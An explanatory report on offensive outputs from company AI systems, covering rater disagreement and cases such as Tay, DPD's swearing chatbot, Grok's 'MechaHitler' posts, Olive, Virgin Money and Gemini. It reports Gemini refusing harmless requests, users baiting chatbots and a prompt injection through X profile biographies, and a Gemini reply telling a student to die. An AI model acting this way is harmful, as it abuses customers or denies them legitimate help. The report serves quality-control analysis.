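# Offensive outputs from company AI systems: quality control and accountability

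## What is an offensive output, and who decides?

An offensive output is text, speech or an image from an AI system that some group of people finds insulting, demeaning or grossly tactless, whether or not it is false or unlawful. In January 2024, the parcel carrier DPD's chatbot swore at a British customer. In September 2026, Voyager, a New Zealand internet provider, pulled an AI-made advert that critics called a damaging stereotype of Pasifika (people of Pacific Island descent). A spokesperson said the company had meant it as humour, according to Nate001 (2026) in *Voyager AI ad pulled*, a thread on the technology forum Geekzone.

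The advert is harder to classify than the swearing, which is obviously offensive. Somebody at Voyager presumably saw the advert before it ran and thought it was funny, and plenty of viewers may have agreed.

### The parts of a company's system

The model is the program that generates the text or image. Most companies do not build their own. The provider is the company that develops and supplies an AI model or system, and the deployer is the company that uses it in its own business. One company can be both, as when an AI developer runs its help desk on its own model.

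The deployer adds several things around the model. Suppose a customer types a question about a late parcel. The software puts a system prompt before the question, which contains instructions the company wrote in advance, such as to stay polite and discuss only deliveries. It also adds relevant company data, perhaps the tracking record and the refund terms. The model generates a reply from all of this. A filter, which is a separate program, checks the customer's message, the reply or both, and blocks or flags what it scores as unacceptable. The human reviewer, if there is one, comes last. An advert can wait a day for review, but a live chat can't, so staff usually read a sample of conversations later, or the ones that customers complain about.

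A working filter can still miss offensive content. On Character.AI, users write characters for chatbots to play. The model receives the user's description of a character much as it would a system prompt, and a keyword filter is supposed to block slurs and profanity when the user enters them. Kieserman, Mai and colleagues (2026), in *Caught in a Mafia Romance*, confirmed that the filter existed but then found a chatbot whose description called it a "pedophile". They reported the chatbot, and it was still there several months later.

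### Offensive, false, harmful, unlawful

These four words overlap in practice, but any one can apply to an output without the others. A shop's chatbot that courteously gives the wrong returns deadline produces a false output. A betting company's chatbot that sends a friendly, accurate bonus offer to a recovering gambler may do harm. A recruiter's system that politely screens out applicants over 50 breaks age-discrimination law in many countries, and the applicants may never find out. The DPD chatbot's swearing was offensive, but as far as anyone can tell it didn't mislead or injure anyone, and in most places it would break no law.

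The distinction matters when counting offensive outputs, because the usual categories do not isolate them. In *Towards Trustworthy AI*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2025) sorted 4,438 Reddit posts and 48,797 comments about seven chatbots into the seven headings of a risk framework from NIST, the US standards institute. The most common complaint was unreliable answers. Offence has no separate heading. In their account of the framework, toxic content falls under safety and derogatory language under fairness, so a company cannot work out from the totals how many people felt insulted.

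Controls meant to prevent offence can also cause it. Virgin Money's chatbot reprimanded a customer for typing the word "virgin" (Hogg, 2025). A refusal can also offend, for instance when a hotel's chatbot declines to discuss a same-sex wedding but gives prices for any other. Tightening the controls therefore tends to replace some complaints with others. The Character.AI users whom Kieserman and colleagues studied objected to both too much sexual content and too little.

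### Why the output alone does not settle it

A Stanford student complained in September 2026 that AI edits to a promotional picture for university dining had changed his race and gender, and said he felt "erased", according to IBTimes UK's *Stanford Student Says Ad Left Him Feeling 'Erased'* (2026). A reviewer who saw only the finished picture would have found nothing to object to, because the offence lay in how the picture differed from the student.

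Sometimes people need to know who made an output to judge whether it is offensive. A South African content creator living in New Zealand used AI to produce "Jarren", an Aboriginal-looking wildlife presenter. The videos attracted hundreds of thousands of followers, but critics called them digital blackface and cultural appropriation, according to OECD's *AI-Generated Indigenous Avatar Sparks Outcry Over Cultural Appropriation* (2026).

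Recognising offensive output also takes cultural knowledge. In a case from before the current wave of AI adverts, RNZ (2024) reported two complaints about a beer named after Kupe, an ancestor of high standing among Māori and Pasifika. A Māori cultural adviser called it "highly offensive", but somebody who has never heard of Kupe would see only a beer label.

Even the presence of a slur doesn't settle whether an output is offensive, because members of the group it targets sometimes use it among themselves with pride or affection. In the annotations for *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026), a study of such reclaimed words, 276 of 600 entries for the N-word are labeled "derogatory", but a filter that matches on the word treats all 600 the same.

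### How far raters disagree

Companies that want to know whether an output offends usually ask people to rate it. The best-known collection of such ratings for chatbots is *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023), from Google Research. In it, 104 American raters judged the same 350 conversations, where three to five raters per conversation is more typical. In every conversation, someone had tried to provoke the chatbot into an unacceptable reply. The raters answered 16 questions on harm, bias, misinformation, politics and policy violations, and one "yes" was enough for an "unsafe" verdict, so "unsafe" covers much more than offence. Just over 60% of the verdicts were safe, 33% unsafe and 6% unsure.

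In-house experts had labelled the same conversations, and their label differed from the crowd's majority on 34% of them. In 30% of the conversations, the experts chose "unsafe" and the crowd's majority chose "safe", and in 4% the reverse happened.

*Whose View of Safety?* (Rastogi, Teh and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to AI-generated images, with 637 raters spread evenly over 30 combinations of age, gender and ethnicity. Black raters gave a higher harm score than White raters with a probability of 0.57, where 0.5 would mean no difference. Women gave a higher score than men with a probability of 0.55. These differences are modest, and the figure for Black and White raters fell to 0.53 when raters were asked how harmful *other people* would find the image. Raters can apparently anticipate some, but not all, of what offends others.

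Small differences between groups' ratings start to matter when a company turns ratings into pass or fail. Rastogi and colleagues simulated panels of five raters and looked for images that one group would probably flag and everyone else would pass. South Asian, Latinx and Black raters each had 24 to 28 such images among the 450 in the "bias" category, or about 6%. The researchers chose images that earlier raters had disagreed on, so the share should be lower among ordinary marketing images.

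A much larger study, Chen and Lee's *Whose Judgments Count?* (2026), analysed the verdicts of 16,221 Americans on 102,463 social-media comments. These are not AI outputs, but they raise the same problem of judgment. For identical comments, women wanted removal 33% of the time and men 30%. Asian respondents wanted removal 39% of the time and Black respondents 35%. Women and Asian respondents did not find the comments more toxic than their counterparts did, but they were readier to have them removed. Because taking offence and wanting removal are separate reactions, a company that surveys its customers should ask about both.

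Careless rating surely explains some of this disagreement, but *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) reports a pattern that carelessness does not explain well. The study used HateXplain, a collection of 20,148 posts. Three raters marked each post as hateful, offensive or normal and highlighted the words that led them to their choice. Raters split on 68% of the offensive posts and only 36% of the normal ones. When two raters disagreed over whether a post was hateful or merely offensive, the words they highlighted overlapped by at least half in 58% of cases, and some pairs highlighted exactly the same words. These raters were responding to the same content but drew the line between offensive and hateful in different places. The collection has no record of who the raters were, so it cannot show whether their backgrounds explain the difference.

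Using an AI model as the judge does not remove the disagreement. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026), the judge models differ on what a safe reply is, and on some material they differ most over cultural sensitivity.

### One hundred raters

Suppose a company shows a draft advert to 100 people, 10 of whom belong to the ethnic group that it depicts.

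| Raters | Number | Object | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members of the group | 10 | 8 | 80% |
| Everyone else | 90 | 2 | 2% |
| All | 100 | 10 | 10% |

A majority vote passes the advert by 90 to 10. It would still pass if all ten members of the group objected, and would fail only if at least 41 outsiders joined them.

Small panels are even more likely to miss the problem. If five of these 100 raters are drawn at random, there is a 58% chance that none of them objects and a less than 1% chance that three or more do. Recruiting more raters from the group helps, but slowly. At the same rates of objection, its members would need 62 of the 100 seats before a majority objected. Chen and Lee found similar figures by simulating moderation by majority vote of five and measuring how much of the toxicity that each group perceived would be removed. Black respondents stayed worse protected than White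 respondents until Black people made up roughly 60% of the pool. Lesbian, gay and bisexual respondents stayed worse protected than everyone else until lesbian, gay and bisexual people made up about 70%.

The 80% also deserves some suspicion because it comes from only ten people. Even if they were drawn at random from the group, eight objections out of ten are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 44% to 97%. A company that takes the number seriously should ask more people in the group.

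### Three standards

The company now has to choose whose objection counts. Reporting the 10% and moving on is also a choice.

Under a majority standard, a company blocks an output when more than half of a representative panel objects. The best argument for this standard is equality, since everyone's reaction counts the same, no small faction has a veto, and the company doesn't have to decide who belongs to which group. The majority will usually be right about swearing or insults aimed at the user, because nearly everyone can imagine being the target. But the standard is close to useless for an advert about a minority, because most of the panel don't belong to that minority.

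A most-affected-group standard blocks the output when enough members of the group it describes object, whatever everyone else thinks. Members of that group are more likely to catch the reference, and they have to live with the stereotype afterwards. *When the Majority is Wrong* (2023) says that the people a statement targets often disagree with the majority of raters, and argues for predicting their ratings separately. But somebody has to find these people and ask them. Muhumuza and colleagues favour recruiting raters from the targeted communities, but concede that repeated exposure to slurs harms those raters and that nobody has settled who may speak for a community. Members of a community also disagree with each other, as they do over the reclaimed slurs.

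Another objection is that a low threshold suppresses legitimate speech. Suppose a company checks every output with panels from 20 different groups and blocks it if any one panel objects. If each panel wrongly objects to 5% of acceptable outputs, and the panels err independently, the company will block 64% of its acceptable outputs. Real panels would not err independently, so the true figure would be lower, but it could still be very high. The rule may also silence some of the people it should protect. Chen and Lee cite earlier research in which both users and algorithms disproportionately flagged posts about personal experiences of racial discrimination as toxic. A chatbot with a low threshold could cut off a customer who is trying to report abuse.

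This objection is much stronger for chatbots than for adverts. A company that drops one advert can make another, and dropping it doesn't stop any customer from saying something.

The remaining option is a written policy, in which the company decides what it will not publish and applies that rule however many people complain. Advertising regulators already work this way. New Zealand's Advertising Standards Authority upheld three complaints about a campaign by Corrections, the prison service, in which its board saw a Māori character "shamed and submissive" beside a white officer, according to The Spinoff's *Behind the scenes of the 4m white saviour Corrections ads*. New Zealand Law Society's *Online election ad ruled misleading for Jacinda Ardern quotes* describes another case, in which four people complained that an advert about a mother and son demeaned absent fathers, and the same regulator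 found no derogatory stereotype. Neither advert involved AI. The regulator was judging content against its code, which is why three complaints could succeed where four failed. A company with such a rule can apply it before launch and can tell a critic which clause it relied on.

Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* that a policy banning "offensive language" leaves unclear whether a lesson may quote such language. They add that clarifying a rule often means choosing between people's values. Training people in a policy also does not guarantee that they notice what it covers. In the study by Rastogi and colleagues, policy-trained raters and two automated filters passed many of the "bias" images that a diverse group of raters found harmful, though they did better on sexually explicit images. In the DICES study by Aroyo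 and colleagues, by contrast, experts were stricter than the crowd, but the two studies used different measures. Aroyo and colleagues compared experts with the crowd majority across all types of safety concern, while Rastogi and colleagues examined bias separately and used the higher of each rater's scores for harm to self and harm to others.

A company that runs both a chatbot and an advertising department should probably have a written policy that says when to count objections and whose to count. The majority can decide what is vulgar. When an output depicts a group and a stated share of that group's members object, it should go to a human reviewer instead of being blocked automatically. The reviewer then needs to know why people objected. Oesterling and colleagues separate raters' mistakes, which call for better training, from unclear rules, which call for redrafting, and from real differences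 in values, which neither will remove. In the advert example, the reviewer could start by asking the eight people what they saw in it.

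## Why do company chatbots say offensive things?

Offensive wording in a chatbot's reply can come from the language model's training or from the text the model is given, which includes the system prompt, the customer's messages and anything the software has added. The model writes a reply one word, or fragment of a word, at a time. At each step, it scores every possible next piece by how well it fits the text so far, then picks one of the more likely ones. Its training determines the scores. Some company chatbots also recite lines that an employee wrote, so the model may not have produced the offensive wording.

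### Learning from hostile users: Tay

Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that imitated a young American woman, on Twitter on 23 March 2016. Its selling point was that it learned. Fortune (2016) explained at the launch that Tay would get smarter the more people talked to it, and would record each user's conversations to tailor its replies to that person. In less than 24 hours, users baited it into racist and antisemitic posts, including praise for Hitler, according to Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025). Microsoft took it down and apologised.

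Microsoft first blamed its chatbot Tay's offensive tweets on "a coordinated effort by some users to abuse Tay's commenting skills", in a statement to eWeek (*Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*). According to the article, Tay began by parroting users and ended up generating offensive remarks itself. A chatbot that parrots repeats a slur to the person who typed it, but one that learns from users can also produce that slur in a conversation with someone who was polite. Blocking slurs in replies prevents much of the parroting. Preventing the chatbot from learning slurs requires a filter or a person to approve messages from the public before they can change its behavior.

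Microsoft had invited strangers to shape its chatbot Tay, so they were only partly to blame for what happened. If Microsoft had paid testers to try to corrupt Tay in private, they would probably have exposed the problem within a day, as the public did.

Microsoft promised to bring Tay back only when it could better anticipate malicious intent. On 30 March it accidentally put Tay back on Twitter during a test, and the bot posted about drugs, according to Wikipedia's *Tay (chatbot)*. In this case, Microsoft lacked a more basic safeguard, a test copy with no connection to the live account.

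Most company chatbots now run on a model that was trained before customers use it, so their insults don't retrain it. A chatbot can still echo hostile users, because its software may include their text in the model's input. In August 2026, X users exploited a loophole involving profile biographies to make the site's chatbot, Grok, post offensive messages, according to International Business Times UK's *Elon Musk's AI Chatbot Grok Rants* (2026). This looks like prompt injection, in which someone plants an instruction in text that the model should treat only as information. Anyone who connects a new source of text to a chatbot has to assume that somebody will write abuse into it, and should test this before release.

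### A customer asks for abuse: DPD

In January 2024, DPD's chatbot could neither help a customer, Ashley Beauchamp, find a parcel nor put him through to a person. He started playing with it, asking for a joke and then a poem about how bad the company was, and eventually got it to swear. BBC's *DPD error caused chatbot to swear at customer* reports that one post about the exchange drew 800,000 views in 24 hours. DPD said that it had used AI in its chat successfully for years, that an error had followed a system update the day before, and that it had immediately disabled the AI part.

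That statement doesn't specify what the update changed. *AI chatbot calls itself 'useless,' writes elaborate poem about its shortcomings* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2024) reports that the chatbot said it wasn't allowed to swear, then swore when Beauchamp asked it to anyway. If the chatbot's reply was accurate, the rule survived the update and the model didn't follow it, but models sometimes describe rules they don't have. Either way, a system prompt is only text at the top of the conversation. Training teaches a model to give that text extra weight, but a customer's insistent requests later in the conversation can sometimes outweigh it.

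A profanity filter on the replies, about the simplest filter a company can install, would have stopped the swearing. It would not have stopped the poem, which was insulting but contained no profanity. To catch that, DPD needed a list of awkward requests for staff to rerun after every update, as software engineers rerun old tests to check whether a change has broken anything.

In *Woolworths' AI agent rambled about its 'mother'* (University of Sydney, 2026), information-systems professor Uri Gal attributes DPD's trouble to launching without adequate oversight. According to DPD, the chatbot had worked for years and the trouble came with a change to it. If that is true, Gal's explanation isn't quite right.

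A company could reasonably treat swearing that a customer requested as much less serious than swearing at someone who only wants a parcel. Beauchamp, who requested it, wasn't hurt and wrote that he had had "an entertaining 10 minutes". But companies can't assume that provocation is rare. *Don't get irrit-AI-ted* (Cawley, 2026) reported that a third of US chatbot users have sworn at or insulted a chatbot. In a poll of 1,001 US adults described in *Customers Are Ditching Companies That Force Them to Talk to an AI* (Tangermann, 2026), 17% resorted to profanity to get away from an automated agent. Parloa, which sells AI customer-service agents, commissioned that poll and has an interest in making rival systems look infuriating, but both figures are plausible.

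A system that turns hostile without being asked to is more worrying. *Man Ragebaits AI Interviewer With Gibberish Answers and Almost Made It 'Cry'* (International Business Times UK, 2026) describes a video, circulated in October 2026, of a man who answered an AI job interviewer entirely in gibberish and received increasingly hostile responses. He was provoking it on purpose, but a nervous applicant with a bad microphone could give it much the same input. A recruiter testing such a product should therefore include nonsensical answers as well as rude ones.

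### A change outside the model: Grok

Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, answers X users in public. On 8 July 2025, it praised Hitler, called itself "MechaHitler" and posted antisemitic replies, sometimes without being prompted to, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025).

xAI (2025) traced the posts to a change in code "upstream" of the chatbot, meaning code that runs before the model receives its text. At about 11pm Pacific time on 7 July, an update attached an old set of instructions to what Grok was already receiving. Staff noticed strange replies the next morning and switched Grok off on X at 3.13pm. The update had been live for 16 hours.

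xAI ran ablations, removing parts of Grok's instructions to see whether its behaviour changed, and blamed three lines. One told Grok not to be afraid to offend "people who are politically correct". The other two, which would look harmless in most system prompts, told Grok to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and to reply like a human and keep things engaging. In a thread full of neo-Nazis, though, a reply that matches the tone is a neo-Nazi reply. xAI concluded that the lines had made Grok follow earlier posts in a thread, including hate speech, when it should have refused.

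Others explained the posts differently. A report by the US broadcaster NPR, carried by Michigan Public, pointed to a line that xAI had added to Grok's system prompt the weekend before, telling it to "not shy away" from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. xAI deleted the line on 8 July, and it isn't one of the three that the company later blamed. Musk at first said that Grok had been too compliant with users. In a 12 July post reproduced by Maginative (2025), he wrote that he had spent hours trying to fix the problem through the system prompt, but that there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level". The foundation model is the general model underneath the chatbot, and xAI's statement had said that the cause was independent of it. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, also thought that Grok's training and the material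 it gathers had probably played a role.

Only xAI could run the experiment, and it published its conclusion without the results. The best evidence in its statement is that the fault affected no other service using Grok's models, which suggests that the model alone was not the cause. The comparison is imperfect because those other services were presumably not replying to threads full of extremists.

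The explanations are compatible. Instructions can only draw out what a model learned in training, and a model trained on little antisemitic writing would imitate it poorly, whatever tone it was told to match. So Musk may well have been right to blame garbage in the training data, while the code update explains why the posts appeared that night and not the week before.

xAI said that it normally tests a new model by itself and then tests the whole chatbot, including red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave. It didn't say whether the code change had bypassed those tests or passed them. A much cheaper check would probably have been enough. Before a release, software can assemble the complete text that the model is about to receive and compare it with the version that somebody approved. Eleven extra instructions would have been hard to miss.

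Publishing the system prompt is no substitute for this. xAI began doing so in May 2025, after Grok repeatedly brought up false claims of "white genocide" in South Africa and the company blamed an unauthorised change to the prompt. If xAI's account of July is right, the published prompt still didn't show everything Grok was receiving, because the code added the old instructions separately.

The episode led to a smaller one when users asked the next version, Grok 4, for its surname. According to an xAI statement quoted by Willison (2025), Grok 4 had no surname, so it searched the web, found the viral "MechaHitler" meme and gave that as its answer. xAI changed the prompt again. After a public failure, a company whose chatbot searches the web should probably test it by asking about itself, since its searches are now likely to find coverage of the failure.

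### A persona that people wrote: Olive

The Australian supermarket chain Woolworths has an assistant called Olive that answers customers online and by phone. In February 2026, callers began to report that it was telling them about its family. One caller, who had phoned to reschedule a delivery, wrote in a post that Olive asked for a date of birth and then "started rambling about how its mother was born in the same year", according to RNZ's *Australian supermarket giant reins in AI assistant claiming to be human* (2026). Another caller disliked the "fake banter" and fake typing sounds so much that they wished Olive harm.

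Olive's small talk contained no slurs, but it was tactless. A remark about a mother, triggered by a date of birth, will eventually reach someone whose own mother has just died. CX Today's *Woolworths “Angry Mother” AI Chatbot Sparks Concerns Over Misleading Responses* (2026) quoted a worker at a different company who described an AI phone agent telling several customers that it had been promoted and wished its dead father were there to celebrate.

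Sources disagree about whether a person or an AI wrote the lines used by Olive, Woolworths' chatbot. Woolworths said that a staff member had written "a number of responses about birthdays" several years earlier to make Olive more personal, and that it had removed them after customers complained. CX Today treated the same remarks as AI-generated and as a warning about generative AI without proper safeguards. It linked them to an upgrade that Woolworths had announced in January, using Google's Gemini models. The Robin Report's *Woolworths’ Chatbot Went Rogue* said that the birthday scripts were real but explained only part of what callers had heard.

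The timing and the wording both support Woolworths' account. According to Mediaweek's *Woolworths reins in AI helper 'Olive' after unhinged 'mother' chats* (2026), the upgraded Olive had not yet launched, and even CX Today expected customers to get it later in the year. Mediaweek also reproduces a line in which Olive tells a caller that its uncle was born in the caller's birth year, that he was one of the first fuel cells, and that this may be where it gets its energy, before asking for the postcode. The joke has a punchline and leads back to the form, so it reads like a copywriter's work. Gal also thought an old decision tree had probably matched each birthdate to a "fun fact".

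Some of the evidence doesn't fit a scripted explanation as well. One X user, whose mother had made the call, wrote that Olive "kept claiming to be a real person" and talked about memories of its mother's angry voice. This account is second-hand, but Woolworths' statement covers only birthday lines, and an angry voice would be a strange thing to include in those. Wilson, who writes the Australian technology newsletter The Sizzle, adds that Olive uses scripts for only some of its responses, and that a supplier had already described Google's AI as running Olive's voice. A model could have taken the mention of a mother from the script and made up more about her. The call records should show whether this happened, because a script produces the same sentence for every caller born in the same year, while a model usually varies its wording.

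On the available evidence, most of the remarks more likely came from a script than from the model. Lines several years old may have caused a fuss only in 2026 because they were tolerable as text in a chat window but creepy in a human-sounding voice with typing noises. If so, somebody should have listened to the old lines when Olive moved to the phone. Testing the model would not have helped much, because testers would have been looking for things the model made up.

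### An old system left running: Virgin Money

Virgin Money's chatbot had the opposite problem from DPD's, insulting a polite customer by policing his language. In January 2025, David Birch, a commentator on financial technology, asked it whether he could merge two of the bank's savings accounts. The chatbot objected to the word "virgin" and threatened to end the conversation if he kept using such language. The bank later confirmed that he could merge the accounts.

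The bank denied that the chatbot was simply blocking the word "virgin". Hogg reported the bank as saying there was "more at work than just single word exception", though it didn't say what. The denial is plausible, since Virgin Money's customers must type its name all the time, and a simple ban would have caused trouble long before. Hogg established that this was one of the bank's older chatbots, running on basic language processing and already due for improvement. A newer one, Redi, which the bank had unveiled in June 2024, handled Birch's question without complaint.

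For about seven months, the bank had one chatbot that could answer the question and an older one, still talking to customers, that couldn't. Testing a politeness filter with the company's own name and the names of its products takes minutes, and it ought to be the first check. Setting a retirement date for the old chatbot when Redi arrived would also have worked. Regularly reviewing the conversations that the old chatbot had threatened to end might have worked too, because reprimands to customers who hadn't sworn would have stood out.

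### A correction pushed too far: Gemini's images

In February 2024 Google added an image generator to its chatbot, Gemini, and three weeks later stopped it from making pictures of people. The generator had produced Black Founding Fathers, a female pope and a dark-skinned German soldier of the Nazi era, and it often refused to show white people, according to Michigan Public's *Google CEO Pichai says Gemini's AI image results "offended our users"* (2024). Conservative commentators accused Google of bias against white people. The picture of the soldier could offend for a different reason, because it showed racial diversity in an army that murdered people to prevent such diversity.

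Google had been trying to fix a real bias. Image collections contain mostly white people, and many show doctors mainly as men, so an uncorrected generator tends to depict doctors as white men. In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, Raghavan (2024), the Google executive responsible, explained that the company had tuned the feature to show a range of people. This works when a user asks for someone walking a dog without describing the person, but the tuning didn't account for requests in which the user or the historical setting had already determined who should appear. Raghavan added that the model had also become "way more cautious" over time than Google intended and had started refusing harmless requests. He didn't explain why.

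Both faults come from testing a correction only on the cases that prompted it. A company that checks only whether pictures of doctors have become more varied will see steady improvement and release the product. Testers also need cases where the correction should change nothing. Raghavan's post gives two good examples, a Black teacher in a classroom and a white veterinarian with a dog, which he says Gemini should draw as asked. Testers could have tried these and a few historical scenes before launch, counting refusals as well as wrong pictures. In a memo to staff, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, promised better launch processes, evaluations and red-teaming, which suggests he too thought the launch process had been at fault.

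### No known trigger: Gemini and the student

In November 2024, Vidhay Reddy, a 29-year-old student in Michigan, was using Gemini for homework about the problems of ageing adults. His sister was beside him when he received a message addressed to "human". It continued, "You are not special, you are not important, and you are not needed," and ended by asking him to die. According to CBS News' *Google AI chatbot responds with a threatening message*, Reddy said it had scared him for more than a day. His sister worried about what such a message might do to someone who was alone and already thinking about self-harm.

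Google described the message Reddy received as an example of the "non-sensical responses" that language models sometimes give. That word is badly chosen, since the message consisted of several grammatical sentences that built to a point, and it was frightening because it made sense. Grok users did get nonsense in August 2026, when the chatbot gave bizarre replies that The American Bazaar's *Grok users report nonsensical responses from the chatbot* (2026) attributed to a technical glitch.

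Nobody has established why Gemini produced the abusive reply. Some people on Reddit suspected a user had manipulated it with a hidden instruction. Reddy denied doing anything to provoke it, and Google did not answer CBS's questions about whether manipulation was possible. The reply may also have occurred by chance. A model normally picks each word partly at random from the more likely candidates, so a service that sends enough replies will eventually send some very improbable ones. Suppose one reply in a million is abusive. A company that reads 10,000 test replies before launch has about a 1% chance of seeing one. If it then sends a million replies a day, its customers will see an average of one abusive reply a day.

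For an output this rare, the better safeguard is a filter that checks each reply before the customer sees it. A message telling the user to die should be among the easiest for such a filter to catch. Google says Gemini has safety filters against violent and disrespectful content and against encouraging harmful acts, so the right sort of filter apparently existed but missed the message. Google said it had acted to prevent similar outputs but did not say how.

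### Model or process?

People often argue about whether the AI or the company was at fault in these incidents. They may be asking whether a better model would have behaved properly in the same circumstances, or whether the company could have prevented the output with the model it had.

| Case | Would a better model have prevented it? | Could the company have prevented it anyway? | Main source for the cause |
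|---|---|---|---|
| Tay | Perhaps | Yes, by screening what it learned from | Microsoft |
| DPD | Probably | Yes, by retesting after the update | DPD |
| Grok, July 2025 | Perhaps | Yes, by checking the full instructions | xAI, partly disputed |
| Olive | No, if the lines were scripted | Yes, by reviewing old scripts | Woolworths, disputed |
| Virgin Money | Yes, and the bank had one | Yes, by retiring the old chatbot | Virgin Money |
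| Gemini's images | Yes | Yes, by testing the exceptions and delaying the launch | Google |
| Gemini and the student | Probably | Only with a filter that worked | Nobody |

The student's case is the clearest example of a failure caused mainly by the model. Gemini's images were also mainly a model failure, although poor testing allowed them to reach users. The Olive and Virgin Money cases were failures of process. So was the Grok case, because a code change triggered the content that the model produced. Tay was mostly a process failure too, because Microsoft chose to let it learn from the public. The DPD case could be either, depending on what the update did, which has not been explained.

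For most companies, the third column matters more than the second. Unless DPD had built its own language model, it could not make the model behave better, but it could rerun some tests. Google and xAI both build and deploy their models, so they could work on both columns. The third column is also easier to fill in with hindsight. Once people know that a chatbot objected to "virgin", testing that word seems obvious, and they tend to overlook the many equally obvious tests that would have found nothing.

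The last column gives some reason to distrust the table, because nearly every explanation comes from the company that had to apologise. Companies may prefer to say that an error occurred after an update, which implies the problem is over, rather than admit that their model will occasionally produce offensive outputs. This would make failures of process look more common than they are.

These cases are not a random sample either. Beauchamp posted funny screenshots, Birch comments on banking technology for a living, and Grok's posts were public on X. A customer who gets the same treatment in a private chat and closes the window leaves no public trace. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) collected 9,001 AI incidents of all kinds from three public databases, covering January 2016 to early September 2026. Of these, 6,129, or 68%, came from a monitor that groups news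 reports, so inclusion depended heavily on what journalists chose to cover. The companies involved reported fewer than 2% of incidents themselves. The databases also define an incident differently, and may record a disputed cause in the title. The AI Incident Database, one of the three, lists Olive's remarks as anecdotes that the chatbot "reportedly generated" after the Gemini upgrade, an account Woolworths denies.

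Nobody can work out from public cases how often company chatbots offend people. Calculating the rate requires the number of offensive replies and the total number of replies. News reports cover only a small, unrepresentative share of the offensive replies, and only the companies have the total. A screenshot of an abusive message looks the same whether such messages appear once in ten thousand conversations, which would be a scandal for a bank, or once in ten billion, which might be the best anyone could do.

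## How do offensive AI-made adverts and messages get published?

Offensive adverts and mass emails go out either because nobody read them first or because somebody read them and sent them anyway. In most of the well-known cases somebody probably did read them, so adding a human reviewer is less effective than it sounds.

### A poll that nobody checked

In October 2023, the Guardian reported on the death of Lilie James, a 21-year-old water polo coach, at a school in Sydney. Microsoft had a licence to republish the newspaper's journalism and carried the article on its news service, Microsoft Start. Microsoft's software placed an AI-generated poll next to the article, asking readers why they thought the woman had died. The options were murder, accident and suicide.

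Many readers assumed The Guardian had written an AI-generated poll that Microsoft placed beside one of the newspaper's articles, and one reader wanted a reporter sacked, according to The Guardian's *Microsoft accused of damaging Guardian's reputation with AI-generated poll* (2023). Anna Bateson, the newspaper group's chief executive, complained to Microsoft's president that the group had already asked Microsoft to keep experimental AI away from its articles. Microsoft switched off its polls on all news stories and said that a poll should not have appeared beside an article of this nature.

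There is no sign that any person approved this poll. Somebody approved the feature, which amounted to approving every poll in advance without seeing it. Any poll about how James died would have been grotesque, however it was worded. Microsoft needed a rule about which articles could have polls, and a crude one that excluded stories about deaths would have been enough. It would also have removed some harmless polls, such as those about crime novels, but that would have been a minor loss.

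A reviewer might have caught the poll, but human review doesn't seem to have prevented another Microsoft mistake. In August 2023, the company's travel guide to Ottawa listed the city's food bank as an attraction and suggested going on an empty stomach. Microsoft told The Verge that unsupervised AI had not produced the guide, and that it had combined "algorithmic techniques with human review".

### A condolence email that skipped review

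On 16 February 2023, the diversity office of Peabody College, Vanderbilt University's education school, emailed students about a gunman who had killed three students at Michigan State University three days earlier. The office wrote about community and inclusion, and a line at the bottom of the email cited a paraphrase from ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot. Vanderbilt is a university, but any company's human resources department could make the same mistake.

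The student newspaper, The Vanderbilt Hustler, first reported the story in *Peabody EDI Office responds to MSU shooting with email written using ChatGPT* (2023). An associate dean in the office apologised the next day for poor judgment. The head of the college said the email had not gone through the usual layers of review, and two administrators stepped back from their duties in the office while the college investigated.

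The email also referred to "shootings" in Michigan, although there had been only one. ChatGPT had no web access at the time and its training data ended in 2021. Its only information about the attack was what somebody typed in, so it could produce only condolences general enough to fit any shooting.

In the usual review, a careful reader might have corrected the plural and asked for something more personal, but a less careful one might have deleted only the last line. The students would then have received almost the same message and probably never complained.

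### An advert that seemed funny: Voyager

Nobody outside Voyager seems to know who approved the Pasifika advert that the company withdrew in September 2026. Voyager said it had meant to be funny, which makes an accident unlikely because it implies that someone at the company had noticed the joke before the advert was published.

The person who approved the advert may not have known the history of the stereotype it used. In *Mixed Messages*, Bannister (2022) found that Māori and Pasifika men appeared more and more often in New Zealand television adverts from 2000 to 2019, but in stereotyped roles. He links this increase partly to local comedy. A New Zealander who grew up with those adverts could easily take a familiar comic type for harmless fun, even though the people it stereotypes have seen the same joke for twenty years.

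The software may have made this worse. University of Waikato's *Historical images made with AI recycle colonial stereotypes and bias* reports that researchers gave Sora, OpenAI's video generator, open-ended prompts for scenes from New Zealand's past to see what it showed by default. The same prompts repeatedly produced nearly identical images. These were historical scenes rather than adverts, and it is unclear which tool Voyager used. But if other generators behave similarly, a marketing team can't remove a stereotype just by running the same prompt again, because someone has to recognise the stereotype and describe something else.

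The New Zealand prison service's campaign with the submissive Māori character was made without AI but failed in a similar way. The Spinoff reported that the campaign cost $4 million, so many people presumably worked on it before it aired.

Voyager had already made a publishing mistake that year. In May, its chief executive apologised for resharing a social media post late at night without reading it fully, according to 1News' *Dumped media awards sponsor 'sorry' for social media post* (2026). The New Zealand media awards that Voyager had been sponsoring went ahead without a sponsor. Nothing connects this to the advert, but it shows that people also publish things they haven't checked when no AI is involved.

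### An advert that meant to provoke: Frida Kahlo

In November 2026 the fashion house Les Énervés released an AI-made video of the Mexican painter Frida Kahlo driving a bus through Paris and chewing gum. The Mona Lisa and Vincent van Gogh are among the passengers. In 1925, when Kahlo was 18, a tram hit the bus she was riding in and a metal handrail went through her pelvis. She had pain and repeated operations for the rest of her life.

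Critics said the video trivialised the accident and exploited Frida Kahlo commercially, according to *Φρίντα Κάλο* (Orfanidou, 2026), an article in the Greek edition of HuffPost. The fashion house defended it as a symbolic reversal of history, presumably meaning that the injured passenger is now the driver.

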